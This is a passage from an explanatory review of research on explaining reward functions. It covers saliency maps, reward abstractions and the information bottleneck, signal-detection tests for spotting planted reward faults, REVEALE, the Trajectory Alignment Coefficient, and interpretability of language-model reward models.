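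Showing the bars and saliency maps together seemed to add more time pressure than the sum of what each added alone. Anderson and colleagues estimated the combined group's expected time pressure by adding the extra pressure from the bars and the extra pressure from the maps to the pressure of the game itself. The combined group reported significantly more than this estimate (d = 0.59). This result calls for caution because the test they used is meant for paired measurements, such as two from the same person, but these figures came from different groups. The combined group also had up to four rows of saliency maps where the maps-only group had one, so part of the extra pressure may come from the additional maps and not from combining two kinds of explanation.

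More information sometimes made predictions worse. At three decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate of the four groups, and the group without explanations was the most accurate. At one of these decisions, a participant without explanations correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to weigh the agent's own health, then friend against enemy, then the enemies' health, and predicted incorrectly. At four other decisions, at least 75% of the participants without explanations predicted correctly. Anderson and colleagues therefore suggest letting people choose when to see an explanation.

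### The broadest comparison of reward explanations

Saliency maps and decomposition bars both explain a trained agent. Sanneman and Shah compared techniques for explaining the reward itself in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, which appears to be the broadest such comparison. They varied the reward function's complexity (its number of features) and measured both workload and reward understanding.

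As the number of features increased, workload rose and understanding fell. Giving people direct information about the reward was effective at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information was associated with higher workload. Abstractions supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. When the reward was complex, abstractions were also associated with lower workload and better ratings from participants.

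The two approaches that worked best both describe features, which goes against Sanneman and Shah's prediction that showing behaviour would work better once the reward became complex. The prediction could still hold for other kinds of complexity, such as features that mean nothing to a human reader.

The choice of tests may have contributed to these results, since direct information has an advantage when a question asks for the features and weights that it contains. Part of the drop in understanding could also come from the scoring. If participants have to name and rank every feature, a reward with ten features gives them many more chances to make a mistake than a reward with three, even if they understand both equally well. The workload finding doesn't have this problem, because the ratings have no right answer.

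### Busy users and several agents

In her thesis, Sanneman also varied task complexity (the number of tasks a person had to do at once when the explanation arrived) and team complexity (the number of agents sharing the work). Across her experiments, complete and direct information about the reward tended to come with higher workload. Abstractions were a promising compromise, but their success depended on how well they suited the domain, the situation and the user.

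Varying the number of tasks makes sense because workload depends on how much capacity a person has left. Suppose the delivery robot has a reward function with 20 features. Its owner can study the full list at her desk, but someone sorting mail while the robot waits has less attention to spare and may only take in the first few lines. A test in which participants only read would make the full list look more suitable for the mailroom than it is.

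Participants gave better ratings to scenarios with more agents. Sanneman suggests that several agents with simple, separate plans may be easier to interpret than a few agents with complicated plans. For example, staff might prefer three robots that each serve one floor to one robot that plans routes across all three. The ratings were subjective, so they don't show that people understood the larger teams better. And if adding agents also simplifies each agent's plan, the ratings can't show which change people liked.

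### Measuring how much an explanation contains

A designer who wants to reduce effort without losing too much understanding could simply shorten the explanation, but the number of lines is a crude guide. Sanneman and colleagues used the information bottleneck, a mathematical method for summarising data while keeping what is needed to predict something else. It chooses an abstraction that makes this quantity as large as possible:

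I(Y;Z) − βI(X;Z)

X stands for the features of a situation, Y for its reward and Z for the group in which the explanation places it. I is mutual information, the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. I(X;Z) is the complexity of the explanation and I(Y;Z) is its informativeness about the reward. β sets how heavily complexity is penalised, so a higher β leads to fewer, coarser groups.

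Suppose the delivery robot meets four errands equally often. Handing over a parcel on the spot earns 10. Delivering one a segment away earns 9. Carrying one 4 segments over a bumpy floor, with one spill, earns 10 − 5 − 4 = 1, and waiting at the dock earns 0. An explanation could list all four values or put errands into groups and state only each group's average:

| Groups | Complexity | Stated values | Mean squared error |
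|---|---|---|---|
| {10}, {9}, {1}, {0} | 2 bits | 10, 9, 1, 0 | 0 |
| {10, 9}, {1, 0} | 1 bit | 9.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| {10, 1}, {9, 0} | 1 bit | 5.5, 4.5 | 20.25 |
| {10, 9, 1, 0} | 0 bits | 5 | 20.5 |

The mean squared error is the same distortion that Sanneman and colleagues computed for their heat maps. Grouping the errands into good ones and poor ones halves the complexity and loses almost no accuracy, since every stated value is off by only 0.5. The other pairing is just as complex, but every value is off by 4.5, which is hardly better than using a single average for all the errands.

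Informativeness is the same for these two pairings. The four rewards are all different, so learning an errand's group narrows the reward from four possible values to two in either pairing, which is 1 bit of information. Both pairings score 1 − β, even though one leaves a choice between 10 and 9 and the other a choice between 10 and 1. Sanneman and colleagues measure distortion because informativeness doesn't reflect that some errors are worse than others.

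In this example, the formula wouldn't favour pairs over the alternatives. The full list scores 2 − 2β and the single group scores 0, so the full list scores highest when β is below 1 and the single group when it is above 1. The method favours sensible pairs only if we treat nearby rewards as easy to confuse. If a reader can't tell 10 from 9 or 1 from 0, the full list contains 1 useful bit and scores 1 − 2β. The good pairing contains the same useful bit at half the complexity and scores 1 − β, while the bad pairing contains no useful information and scores −β. The good pairing therefore scores highest whenever β is between 0 and 1.

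### Complexity, distortion and what people reported

Sanneman and colleagues wanted to test whether complexity predicts workload and distortion predicts understanding, so they needed explanations that were equally complex but differed in accuracy. For the five-by-five grid described earlier, they based some heat maps on the real rewards and others on the position of each square. The position-based maps divided the grid into strips, which showed little about where the rewards were. Three ways of making maps and five levels of complexity gave 15 maps for each reward function. Participants filled in the NASA-TLX after the ranking and route tests.

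The second experiment, on collecting coloured samples, used 122 colours. Under one reward function, a colour's reward was its amount of blue. The other divided the amounts of blue into eight bands with irregular rewards, so that almost identical colours could have very different values. The colour experiment had 47 participants, of whom Sanneman and colleagues excluded two, which left 45, the same number as in the grid experiment. The table adds the workload results and the colour experiment to the Spearman correlations given earlier for the grids:

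| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Route and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, smooth | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (p = 0.13) |
| Colours, smooth | −0.47 | Weak, not significant | 0.24 (p = 0.06) |
| Colours, irregular | −0.40 | Weak, not significant | 0.18 (p = 0.11) |

All entries without a note were significant at p < 0.001. More complex maps went with higher workload in all four cases, but only the random grid gave a significant correlation by itself. Some people report high workload whatever they see, which can hide a real effect. When Sanneman and colleagues combined both answers from each participant and allowed for such personal differences, the effect was significant in both experiments. The fitted lines were:

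- Grid: workload = 79.8 + 33.5 × complexity
- Colours: workload = 156.2 + 39.4 × complexity

Each extra bit, equivalent to doubling the number of equal-sized regions, therefore added between 33 and 40 points. These scores are on a larger scale than Mira's. Six 21-point ratings add up to at most 126, less than the 156 predicted for a colour map with no information, so the scores are probably totals of six ratings, each out of 100. If so, one bit adds about 6 points to the average rating, a modest increase in effort.

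Complexity and distortion were not entirely independent, because maps made from the real rewards became more accurate as they became more complex. Each statistical model included only one of the two measures, so the models can't show whether an inaccurate map is more tiring than an accurate map of the same complexity. A misleading map might, for example, be especially frustrating, and the NASA-TLX includes frustration.

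Sanneman and colleagues give two possible reasons why route scores did not track distortion in the colour experiment. The first is that participants may have guessed, since some drew the best route even though their map was useless. Each route had to be a shortest path covering nine squares, which takes eight moves, and there are at most 70 such paths. A random guess therefore had at least a 1 in 70 chance of being the best route, and many other routes might have scored nearly as well. The second reason is that the display was more complicated, because participants had to look up each sample's colour on a separate chart before planning a route.

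The colour data also don't rule out an effect. In the combined analysis, route scores fell as distortion rose, at about half the rate in the grid experiment (−1.11 compared with −2.19 per unit of distortion), but this could be chance (p = 0.12). A follow-up could print each sample's value on the route map and choose maps on which random routes score badly. If route scores then clearly fell as distortion rose, the original failure would be better explained by the test and the display than by the abstractions.

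The feature ranking may also have been the easier test because, like feature sub-selection, it ignores sign. In the sample answer that Sanneman and colleagues showed participants, squares worth +1 and squares worth −1 tied for first, so a participant who confused the two could rank every square correctly and still draw a terrible route.

Sanneman and colleagues see some evidence that smoothly varying rewards are better suited to abstraction, because feature ranking followed distortion more closely with those rewards. The difference was considerable in the grid experiment, but the correlations in the colour experiment, −0.47 and −0.40, are too similar to distinguish with only 45 participants.

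### From a workload limit to an explanation

Designers could use these results to work out how much complexity their highest acceptable workload allows, then choose the explanation with the least distortion at that complexity. For example, a limit of 130 points on the workload scale used in the grid experiment corresponds to (130 − 79.8)/33.5 = 1.5 bits on the fitted line, which is enough for two regions of equal size but not for four.

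The same limit would rule out every map in the colour experiment, where even a map with no information has a predicted workload of 156. Much of the workload there came from the task, so a limit makes sense only for the task in which researchers measured it. The fitted lines also describe an average participant, so someone with less experience or more distractions might reach the limit with a much simpler map.

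The designer must also know the real reward function to compute distortion. Sanneman and colleagues expect their exact method to become slow in larger domains, and they point to faster approximations. The number of bits also doesn't depend on the display. A confusing chart and a clear one are equally complex by this measure if they group situations in the same way, but people may find one much harder to read.

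### Reporting understanding and effort together

If one technique leads to better understanding and another takes less effort, neither is better in general. A fair report keeps both and drops only the techniques that some other technique beats on both measures. Here are invented results for the delivery robot with 20 features. Understanding is the share of route questions that participants answered correctly, and effort is their average rating of mental demand:

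| Explanation | Understanding | Effort | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of weights | 85% | 70 | Keep |
| Full list and clips | 82% | 76 | Drop: the full list is better on both |
| Merged features | 75% | 40 | Keep |
| Decomposition bars | 70% | 55 | Drop: merged features are better on both |
| Two clips | 50% | 30 | Keep |
| No explanation | 35% | 20 | Keep |

The remaining choice depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for a fault would choose the full list, because missing a feature could delay her by days. For colleagues who share the corridor, the building's manager might require at least 70% understanding and then choose merged features, the explanation that meets this requirement with the least effort. Someone who looked only at average understanding would give everyone the full list.

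Dividing understanding by effort gives a ranking that depends on where the effort scale starts. With the raw ratings, merged features rank first, with 75/40 = 1.9 percentage points of understanding per point of effort, compared with 50/30 = 1.7 for the clips. But people reported an effort of 20 with no explanation, so a researcher might reasonably subtract 20 from every rating. The clips would then rank first, with 50/10 = 5, compared with 75/20 = 3.75 for merged features. The decisions in the table are the same on either scale.

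Small differences shouldn't decide which techniques are dropped. The full list beats the combination of list and clips by 3 percentage points and 6 points of effort, but with 30 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The researcher should therefore mark the combination as undecided. Repeating the comparison separately for feature scores and behavioural scores is also useful.

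The table should keep the row for no explanation, even though nobody would choose that option. If clips had raised effort from 20 to 30 while understanding stayed at 35%, no other explanation in the table would have beaten them on both measures. Only the comparison with no explanation would have shown that the extra effort was wasted.

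## Testing whether explanations help people find and fix a wrong reward function

Someone can understand a reward function perfectly and still not notice that it is wrong. Suppose the engineers meant to give the delivery robot a spill weight of −5 but typed −2. A visitor who reads the three-line card can repeat all three weights and correctly predict that the robot will take the ramp, so she gets full marks on the tests described so far. She has no reason to object, because the card doesn't include what the engineers intended. To find the fault, she has to compare the reward with the intended goal, and to fix it, she has to know which change will lead to the intended behaviour.

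### Planting faults and scoring repairs

To test whether explanations help people find and fix faults, a researcher can start with a sound reward function, make several copies and plant a fault in some of them. The fault might be a weight that is too small, a reversed sign, a missing feature or an extra feature that shouldn't count. Participants first read what the designers wanted. They then see an explanation of one copy and say whether they accept that copy, which part, if any, is wrong, and what should replace it.

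The description of the goal has to be precise enough that the faulty weight is clearly wrong. If participants read only that the robot should avoid spills within reason, they could defend a weight of −2. The instruction "Accept a spill only if it saves more than 5 segments" rules out that weight without stating any weight.

The second question is necessary because people can reject a faulty reward for the wrong reason. The third shows whether they can act on what they found. Because different weights can produce the same behaviour, it is better to score a repair by letting the robot plan its route with the repaired reward and then counting the points this route earns under the intended one. Here are three possible spill weights in two buildings, one with a ramp that saves 4 segments and one with a ramp that saves 8:

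| Spill weight | Ramp saves 4 | Ramp saves 8 | Points lost in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (the planted fault) | Takes the ramp, loses 1 | Takes the ramp, loses 0 | 1 |
| −4.5 (repair) | Avoids the ramp, loses 0 | Takes the ramp, loses 0 | 0 |
| −500 (repair) | Avoids the ramp, loses 0 | Avoids the ramp, loses 3 | 3 |

Both repairs change the correct weight in the correct direction, but the second makes the robot perform worse than it did before the repair. A researcher who tested the repairs only in the first building would give both the highest score.

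The researcher also has to decide how much harm makes a reward faulty. *Value Alignment Verification* counts a robot as approximately aligned if, from every starting point, its policy earns within a chosen tolerance of what the best policy would earn, both measured under the person's reward. In these buildings, −4.5 is sound and −2 is faulty with a tolerance of half a point, but both would be sound with a tolerance of 1 point.

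### Why the test needs sound rewards too

Suppose people who see explanation technique A reject 80% of faulty rewards and 40% of sound ones. People who see technique B reject 60% of faulty rewards and 10% of sound ones. Which technique looks better depends on how many of the rewards in the test are faulty:

| Share of rewards that are faulty | Correct with A | Correct with B | Correct if one accepts everything |
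|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 60% | 0% |
| Half | 70% | 75% | 50% |
| A tenth | 62% | 87% | 90% |

For example, if a tenth of the reward functions are faulty, A's readers judge 80% of the faulty ones and 60% of the sound ones correctly, for a total of 8% + 54% = 62%. A scores higher than the other technique if the researcher tests only faulty reward functions, but someone who rejected everything without reading it would get a perfect score on that test. The percentage correct can also mislead when faults are rare. As the last row shows, someone who accepts everything then scores higher than readers using either technique, despite never finding a fault.

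Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signals from noise, separates the ability to tell faulty from sound rewards from the general readiness to reject. It assumes that each reward arouses some amount of suspicion, with faulty ones arousing more on average, and that a reader rejects a reward when suspicion passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages:

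d′ = z(share of faulty rewards rejected) − z(share of sound rewards rejected)

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes 0.84. For A, d′ is 0.84 − (−0.25), or about 1.1. For B, it is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Someone who can't tell the rewards apart has a d′ of 0, however many they reject.

B's readers are therefore better at telling faulty rewards from sound ones, and A's readers catch more faults only because they reject more readily. If B's readers lowered their threshold until they also rejected 40% of sound rewards, the model predicts that they would catch 90% of the faulty ones. This prediction assumes that readers' suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for both kinds of reward. Researchers can check this by asking participants how sure they are of each answer.

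But if people go on using the techniques as they did in the test, A can still be the better choice when missing a fault is expensive. Take 100 rewards, of which 10 are faulty. Suppose that rejecting a sound reward wastes an hour of an engineer's time, and that a missed fault costs 20 hours more than one caught early:

| | Missed faults | Sound rewards rejected | Cost in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique A | 2 | 36 | 76 |
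| Technique B | 4 | 9 | 89 |
| Accept everything | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Reject everything | 0 | 90 | 90 |

A is better than B when a missed fault is more than 13.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Above 27 times, rejecting every reward is best, and the engineers might as well inspect them all without an explanation.

A team that can't quantify the harm of a missed fault can instead set a limit for each kind of error. *Value Alignment Verification* does this for robots by looking for the shortest test that misaligned robots rarely pass and aligned robots rarely fail, with a separate limit on each error rate. If the engineers will accept missing at most a quarter of the faults, A qualifies and B doesn't.

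### Correcting a learned reward through its explanations

Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* describes REVEALE, a method with a built-in cycle of rejecting and repairing. It is meant for agents that learn a reward from ranked runs. The main example is a self-driving car whose training data always show the driver stopping for people walking dogs, but never show a dog crossing the road alone. "Stop for people with dogs" fits these data as well as "stop for people or dogs", but only the second would make the car stop for a stray.

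A human tester picks a situation from the data and requests an explanation of the car's reward there. The explanation gives the reward and a feature attribution, which is a number for each feature showing how much it affects the reward. If the number for dogs is low, the tester can see the problem even though the dangerous situation is missing from the data. The tester then rejects the explanation and either supplies the correct numbers or compares the explanation with one from another reward that fits the data and picks the better one. REVEALE uses this feedback to update its estimate of the reward, and the cycle repeats until the tester accepts every explanation.

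How much the tester can correct depends on the type of attribution. For a linear reward, the gradient (the change in reward per unit of each feature) is the list of weights, so a tester who supplies the correct gradient for the delivery robot has specified its whole reward function (10, −5, −1). The saliency maps in REVEALE drop the signs and show 10, 5 and 1, which leaves 2³ = 8 possible reward functions. Picking the better of two gradient explanations halves the range of possible rewards on average, so 7 such choices would remove more than 99% of it. Mahmud and his co-authors derive the halving result for randomly generated explanations and note that it may not hold for real ones.

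REVEALE was tested in five simulated domains. In the one with pedestrians and dogs, the best possible policy lost 2.00 points on average. Agents that learned from ranked runs alone lost 4.19, and agents that also received feedback on gradients lost 2.01. Feedback on saliency maps raised the loss to 15.6, because the maps showed that dogs matter but not whether stopping for them is good or bad. The paper concludes that every type of explanation improved on learning without explanations, based on how accurately the learned rewards ranked new runs, but in this domain the agents trained with saliency feedback behaved much worse than those trained without explanations.

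The paper reports no human participants. It averages results over 60 random seeds and assumes that the tester's feedback is accurate, so the results show what REVEALE could achieve with a perfect tester. Real testers may do far worse. The linear version assigns zero probability to any reward that conflicts with a single piece of feedback, so one wrong choice would permanently rule out the intended reward. The experiments with linear rewards used 64 choices between explanations, and someone who chooses correctly 95% of the time has only about a 4% chance of getting all 64 right. Before running REVEALE with people, a researcher would need to find out how often people pick the better explanation, and probably make the method more tolerant of wrong choices.

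### A score that helps practitioners judge rewards

Practitioners have judged and designed rewards in two experiments with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, the measure introduced earlier of agreement between two rankings of runs. The coefficient is an aid for judging rewards and doesn't explain them. A low score means that a reward ranks runs differently from an expert, but any of the weights could be the cause.

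*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* defines the coefficient so that it can handle ties:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P counts the pairs of runs that the expert and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q counts the pairs they rank in opposite orders. X₀ counts the pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y₀ counts those tied only in the expert's ranking. Suppose the robot's owner prefers the corridor run to the ramp run, and both to a run that delivers nothing. The intended spill weight of −5 gives the same order and scores 1. A weight of −4 ties the corridor and ramp runs and scores 2/√(3 × 2) = 0.82. A weight of −2 ranks the ramp run first and scores (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If the owner had ranked only runs on the level floor, all three weights would have scored 1.

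In the paper's example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A trip with a 10% chance of crashing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so the reward favours it over staying parked, though most people would disagree. The car's reward gets a coefficient of 0.67, which reveals a conflict, but an engineer still has to work out that the crash penalty is too small and must exceed 90 to reverse the order.

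In the paper's user study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners chose between pairs of reward functions for an agent in a small grid world. The agent must avoid hunger but can't eat while thirsty. Participants reviewed 12 runs ranked by an "expert", then made four choices in each of three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart of the rankings. A choice was right if agents trained on the chosen reward function did better than agents trained on the other.

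The abstract sums up the results in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* with three figures that need some unpacking:

- *Success up 41%.* This is a relative gain: the rise from 65% to 93% mentioned earlier is 28 percentage points. With 11 people making four choices per condition, it would fit a rise from 29 right choices to 41.
- *Workload cut 1.5-fold.* The average rating fell from 3.19 to 1.96 on a scale from 1 to 7, or to 1.83 with the chart. Since the scale doesn't start at zero, a drop of about 1.2 points is a clearer description than a ratio.
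- *Preferred by 82%.* This appears to mean that 9 of the 11 found the information in one of the two conditions with the coefficient most useful. As two of the three options included it, people voting at random would produce 9 or more such votes about 23% of the time.

Testing 11 people was enough to show that the coefficient helped in this task, because every participant tried all three conditions and the gain in success was large (p = 0.01). However, the sample is too small to estimate how much practitioners in general would benefit. For example, a result of 9 out of 11 is compatible with a true share between about 48% and 98%.

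The study had other limits that more participants would not have removed. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward avoided hunger for fewer than 2 steps out of 200 on average, compared with 30 to 52 steps for the better one. These faults are large, so the study provides little evidence about subtle ones. The researchers also ranked the 12 runs themselves instead of using a real expert. They ranked them by the number of steps without hunger, which also determined which choices were right, so the coefficient gave participants information derived from the answer key. A real expert would make mistakes and would need time to rank the runs, and the study's timings don't include that time.

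In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) came closer to a repair test. They asked 11 practitioners to tune the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft has to land between two flags. This time one of the researchers chose the better run in each pair of clips. All participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward and scored the reward by how often the agents touched down on the landing pad in 125 attempts.

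The average success rate was 63% with the coefficient and 20% without it, and participants with the coefficient reported a workload about 30% lower. The difference in success was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.042), but a two-sided test would give roughly 0.08. Only five participants worked without the coefficient. Their average of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.20, implies that one designed a reward that almost always worked and the other four designed rewards that almost never did, so one more successful participant would have doubled the group's average.

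This experiment shows that scoring people's reward functions by the behaviour those functions produce is practical. It tested reward design, because participants chose all the weights themselves and had no planted fault to find. To test explanations, a researcher could give all participants the same faulty weights to start with and give different groups different explanations. The task would take patience, since participants in this experiment changed their weights 44 times on average with the coefficient and 50 times without it.

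### Explanations of reward models that score answers

A reward model that scores a language model's answers is harder to debug, because nobody set its weights by hand and the designers' intention exists mainly as a large set of human choices between answers. Researchers have still found many ways to describe what such a model rewards.

Some teams train the model to give separate scores for named qualities such as helpfulness or safety, which resembles reward decomposition. The names can be misleading because good answers tend to be helpful, correct and clear at the same time, so a score called "helpfulness" might track clarity instead. Testing whether the score matches its name requires pairs of answers that differ in helpfulness but hardly at all in anything else.

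In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) estimate something like a list of weights for a finished reward model. They had a language model label the texts in a dataset of 160,800 pairs for 19 features, then used regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to the reward. Harmless texts scored 2.09 points higher than harmful ones, other things being equal. Before training on this dataset, the reward model had scored them 0.85 points lower. Training also reduced the bonus for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81 points. These figures would fit on a card like the delivery robot's, but they are averages and depend on the language model's labels.

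Learned features come from inside the network, so researchers have to name them afterwards. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* uses GPT-4o to name them because there are too many for people to interpret. Its examples include a feature for structured, analytical content and another for ethical considerations. In *SparseRM* (2025), features linked to truthfulness have descriptions such as "WRONG, untrue remarks" and "Joking, kidding, pranks, fooling". Someone looking for a fault would also need to know whether each feature raises or lowers the score, and whether its name is accurate.

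Other explanations use answers as examples. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (2024) alters an answer along a named attribute and checks whether the model's preference flips, though it isn't guaranteed to find an alteration that flips it. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) scores every possible one-token answer to a question about values (a token is a word or part of a word) to list the best and worst. This exposed biases towards certain identity groups.

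He and colleagues, whose phrases describing rewarded behaviour came up earlier, went further and repaired the reward model. From 50 pairs of answers they identified six suspicious preferences, including padding, polished wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty. They then added these flaws to answers that people had rejected, and trained the model to keep preferring the better answer. For one model, accuracy on a benchmark of exploitable flaws rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. But the same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on the explanations. On a second benchmark, which tests for biases in judging, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, but only to 70.1% with ordinary data, so the explanations mattered more there.

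Language models did nearly all the work in this cycle, including rewriting the answers, judging the quality of the explanations and filtering the suspicious preferences. The other studies also evaluate the method or the reward model, using comparisons with other methods, selected examples or agreement with existing human choices. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people recruited online judged answers that differed in length, structure, jargon or flattery, but they did so to provide a human standard for the reward models and did not use explanations. As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published test of whether any of these explanations helps a person find a fault in a reward model.

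### What a test with people could look like

Such a test would again start with a planted fault, for example a preference for long answers. The easiest way to plant it is to add a point to the score for every 100 words, but explanations based on learned features draw on the inside of the network and would miss a rule added outside it. Training the fault into a copy of the model is fairer. The training pairs would label the longer, worse answer as the better one. The researcher can then pad some new answers to check that their scores rise. A control copy should receive the same amount of ordinary training.

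A simple accept-or-reject question is hard to score because the control copy will have faults too, so a participant who rejects it may have found a real flaw. The reward model that Revel and colleagues studied disagreed with the human choices on 26% of pairs, and it isn't clear whether the model or the humans were wrong. On pairs where the reward model disagreed with the human choice both before and after training, their labelling model agreed with the human choice only 34% of the time, compared with 86% on pairs where the reward model agreed both times.

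One solution is to show explanations of both copies side by side, tell participants that the designers want concise answers, and ask which copy departs further from that goal. This reduces the effect of flaws that both copies share and of a person's general readiness to reject. If techniques A and B kept their sensitivities of 1.1 and 1.5, people would pick the faulty copy about 78% and 86% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

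Participants would next describe the fault in their own words. The planted faults should vary, because a method that only tests a fixed list of attributes can find a preference for length if length is on the list, but not a preference for answers that mention a certain brand if brand mentions aren't. If the test used only one of these faults, the choice of fault would determine the result of the comparison.

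To repair the faulty copy, each participant could write 20 pairs of answers and mark the better one in each, and the researcher would retrain the copy on those pairs. A language model would then write 16 answers to each of several new questions, and the repaired copy would score them. If its top-scoring answers are still longer than the control copy's, the repair has failed. Human judges should also compare the top-scoring answers, since a participant might remove the preference for length by training the copy to give high scores to answers that are too short.

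The comparison group should get the same two copies and the same amount of time, but no explanation. They should still be able to type in answers and see the scores, as anyone debugging a reward model already can. A participant might discover the preference for length this way by adding a few empty sentences.

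## Screening techniques with a computer model before recruiting people

A repair test like this could take hours of each participant's time, and a single explanation technique can come in dozens of versions. Wehner and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual trajectories (a run shown next to an altered version, with the average reward for each), tried 30 settings of their method. Testing each setting on 30 people would have required 900 participants. Researchers can avoid much of this effort by first using a computer model to check whether an explanation contains usable information about the reward, since there is little point in showing people one that doesn't.

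### A neural network in place of a participant

Wehner and colleagues used a proxy human, a computer model that stands in for a participant. Their setting was a simulated burning building, a grid of six by six squares in which an agent has 75 steps to rescue seven people and use a fire extinguisher. They trained an agent on a reward of +10 for each rescue and +1 for each step at the extinguisher, recorded 1,000 of its runs and had an algorithm infer a reward function from them. The explanations describe this inferred reward function, which is a neural network. The test has four steps:

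1. *Make the explanations.* Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization, Deviate and Continue, and a random baseline each produced 1,000 pairs of runs. The researchers set aside 200 pairs from each method for testing.
2. *Extract features and labels.* They described every run with 46 numbers, such as how many people the agent rescued and how far it was from the nearest person on average. The label is the average reward per step.
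3. *Train the proxy.* A four-layer neural network learned from 800 pairs to predict the reward of each run and the difference between the two runs in a pair. The second task imitates the way people learn from contrasts.
4. *Test it on unseen pairs.* The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual rewards, which is 1 if they rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. Doubling every reward doesn't affect it, just as doubling every weight doesn't affect the delivery robot.

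On unseen pairs made by the method that had supplied its training pairs, every kind of proxy reached a correlation of at least 0.95. Judged by this test alone, random pairs would have looked as good as carefully chosen ones. The researchers therefore also used a combined test with 200 pairs from each method. Wehner, in the thesis *Counterfactual Explanations of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), gives the correlations, based on ten networks per method:

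| Source of the training pairs | Difference within a pair | Reward of each run |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Deviate and Continue | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Random | 0.15 | 0.31 |

A correlation of 0.60 means the predictions account for about 36% of the variation in rewards. Wehner and colleagues suggest the rest may be unexplained because there were too few examples, the 46 features lose detail, or the pairs don't cover enough situations. The inferred reward function was also noisy and often gave different rewards to situations that looked alike.

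The experiment shows that some pairs are more informative than others, but it doesn't show that pairing runs helps, because it included no proxy that learned from unpaired runs. For a future study with people, Wehner proposes a comparison group that sees twice as many single runs with their rewards. The same comparison would take very little effort with a neural network. The results also come from only one reward function in one small environment.

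### When a different proxy gives a different winner

Wehner and colleagues repeated the test with a linear model, which can only add up weighted features. Deviate and Continue now came first on both tasks, and Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization came second. The paper and the thesis report different correlations for the linear model (0.1 to 0.4 and 0.38 to 0.6, respectively) but the same order. The random pairs came last with either proxy, so a researcher could reasonably drop them, but should test the other two methods with people to choose between them.

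People may also need different explanations from the ones that suit a network. Giving more weight to short runs hardly helped the network, and may have hurt it on one task. Wehner and colleagues warn against concluding that people don't need short runs, because a network can process dozens of features at once and a person only a few. The network also received a list of features, whereas a person watching two runs has to notice what differs. Nobody can study 800 pairs, but Wehner hopes that people would need far fewer because they generally learn better from a handful of examples. This is untested.

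Some informal evidence suggests that people can use the pairs. The researchers and a few acquaintances looked at them and noticed that the inferred reward function sometimes gave no credit for using the extinguisher and often gave higher rewards when the agent stood on a person, even where this had no apparent benefit.

### Measuring fidelity and stability

Other automatic measures don't need a proxy that learns. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *XRL-Bench*, compare seven techniques that score how much each feature of a situation contributes to an agent's choice. They measure fidelity, which is how well the scores match what actually drives the choice, in two ways:

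- *Masking.* Replace the features with the highest scores by zero and check whether the agent still chooses the same action. If the explanation is faithful, the choice should often change. Masking the features with the lowest scores should leave it the same.
- *Adding noise.* Change the highest-scoring features slightly at random and measure how far the agent's output moves. It should move a lot for these features and very little for the lowest-scoring ones.

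For example, the delivery robot takes the corridor, worth 20, over the ramp, worth 19. Masking spills raises the ramp's value to 24, so the robot would take the ramp instead. Masking parcels lowers the corridor's value to −10 and the ramp's to −11, so the robot would still take the corridor. An explanation therefore passes if it gives spills as the reason for the choice and fails if it gives parcels.

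Stability measures whether similar situations get similar explanations. *XRL-Bench* divides the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the situation, and takes the largest ratio over many small changes. If moving the robot 1% further from the ramp changes the scores by 5%, the ratio is 5. A lower ratio is better, but a card that reads "Avoids spills above everything else" in every situation would score 0 and still be false. Stability is therefore only useful alongside fidelity.

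The two kinds of fidelity measure can rank the same techniques very differently. In the game Lunar Lander, Xiong and colleagues' own technique, TabularSHAP, came first of seven on both masking measures but fifth on both noise measures, while TabularLIME came fifth on both masking measures and first on both noise measures. One possible reason is that masking sets a feature to zero, which can be a meaningful value. If the feature is a robot's distance from a ramp, setting it to zero puts the robot on the ramp instead of hiding where it is. Researchers should therefore choose a measure before seeing the results, or report several.

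Fidelity measures don't measure how readable an explanation is. A basketball game in *XRL-Bench* represents each situation with 520 numbers. A list of 520 accurate scores for a single decision would do well on fidelity, but no player could use it. These measures also concern the agent's choices, so to test a reward explanation, a researcher would have to mask or change the inputs to the reward function and see how the reward changes, much as He and colleagues did when they added a described behaviour to an answer and rescored it.

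### Do tests with people reward persuasion?

Xiong and colleagues prefer automatic measures partly because they distrust human evaluation. They argue that relying too heavily on it shifts attention to how persuasive an explanation is, since people tend to favour simple ones. They add that results vary with the testers' skill and that testing takes time and money.

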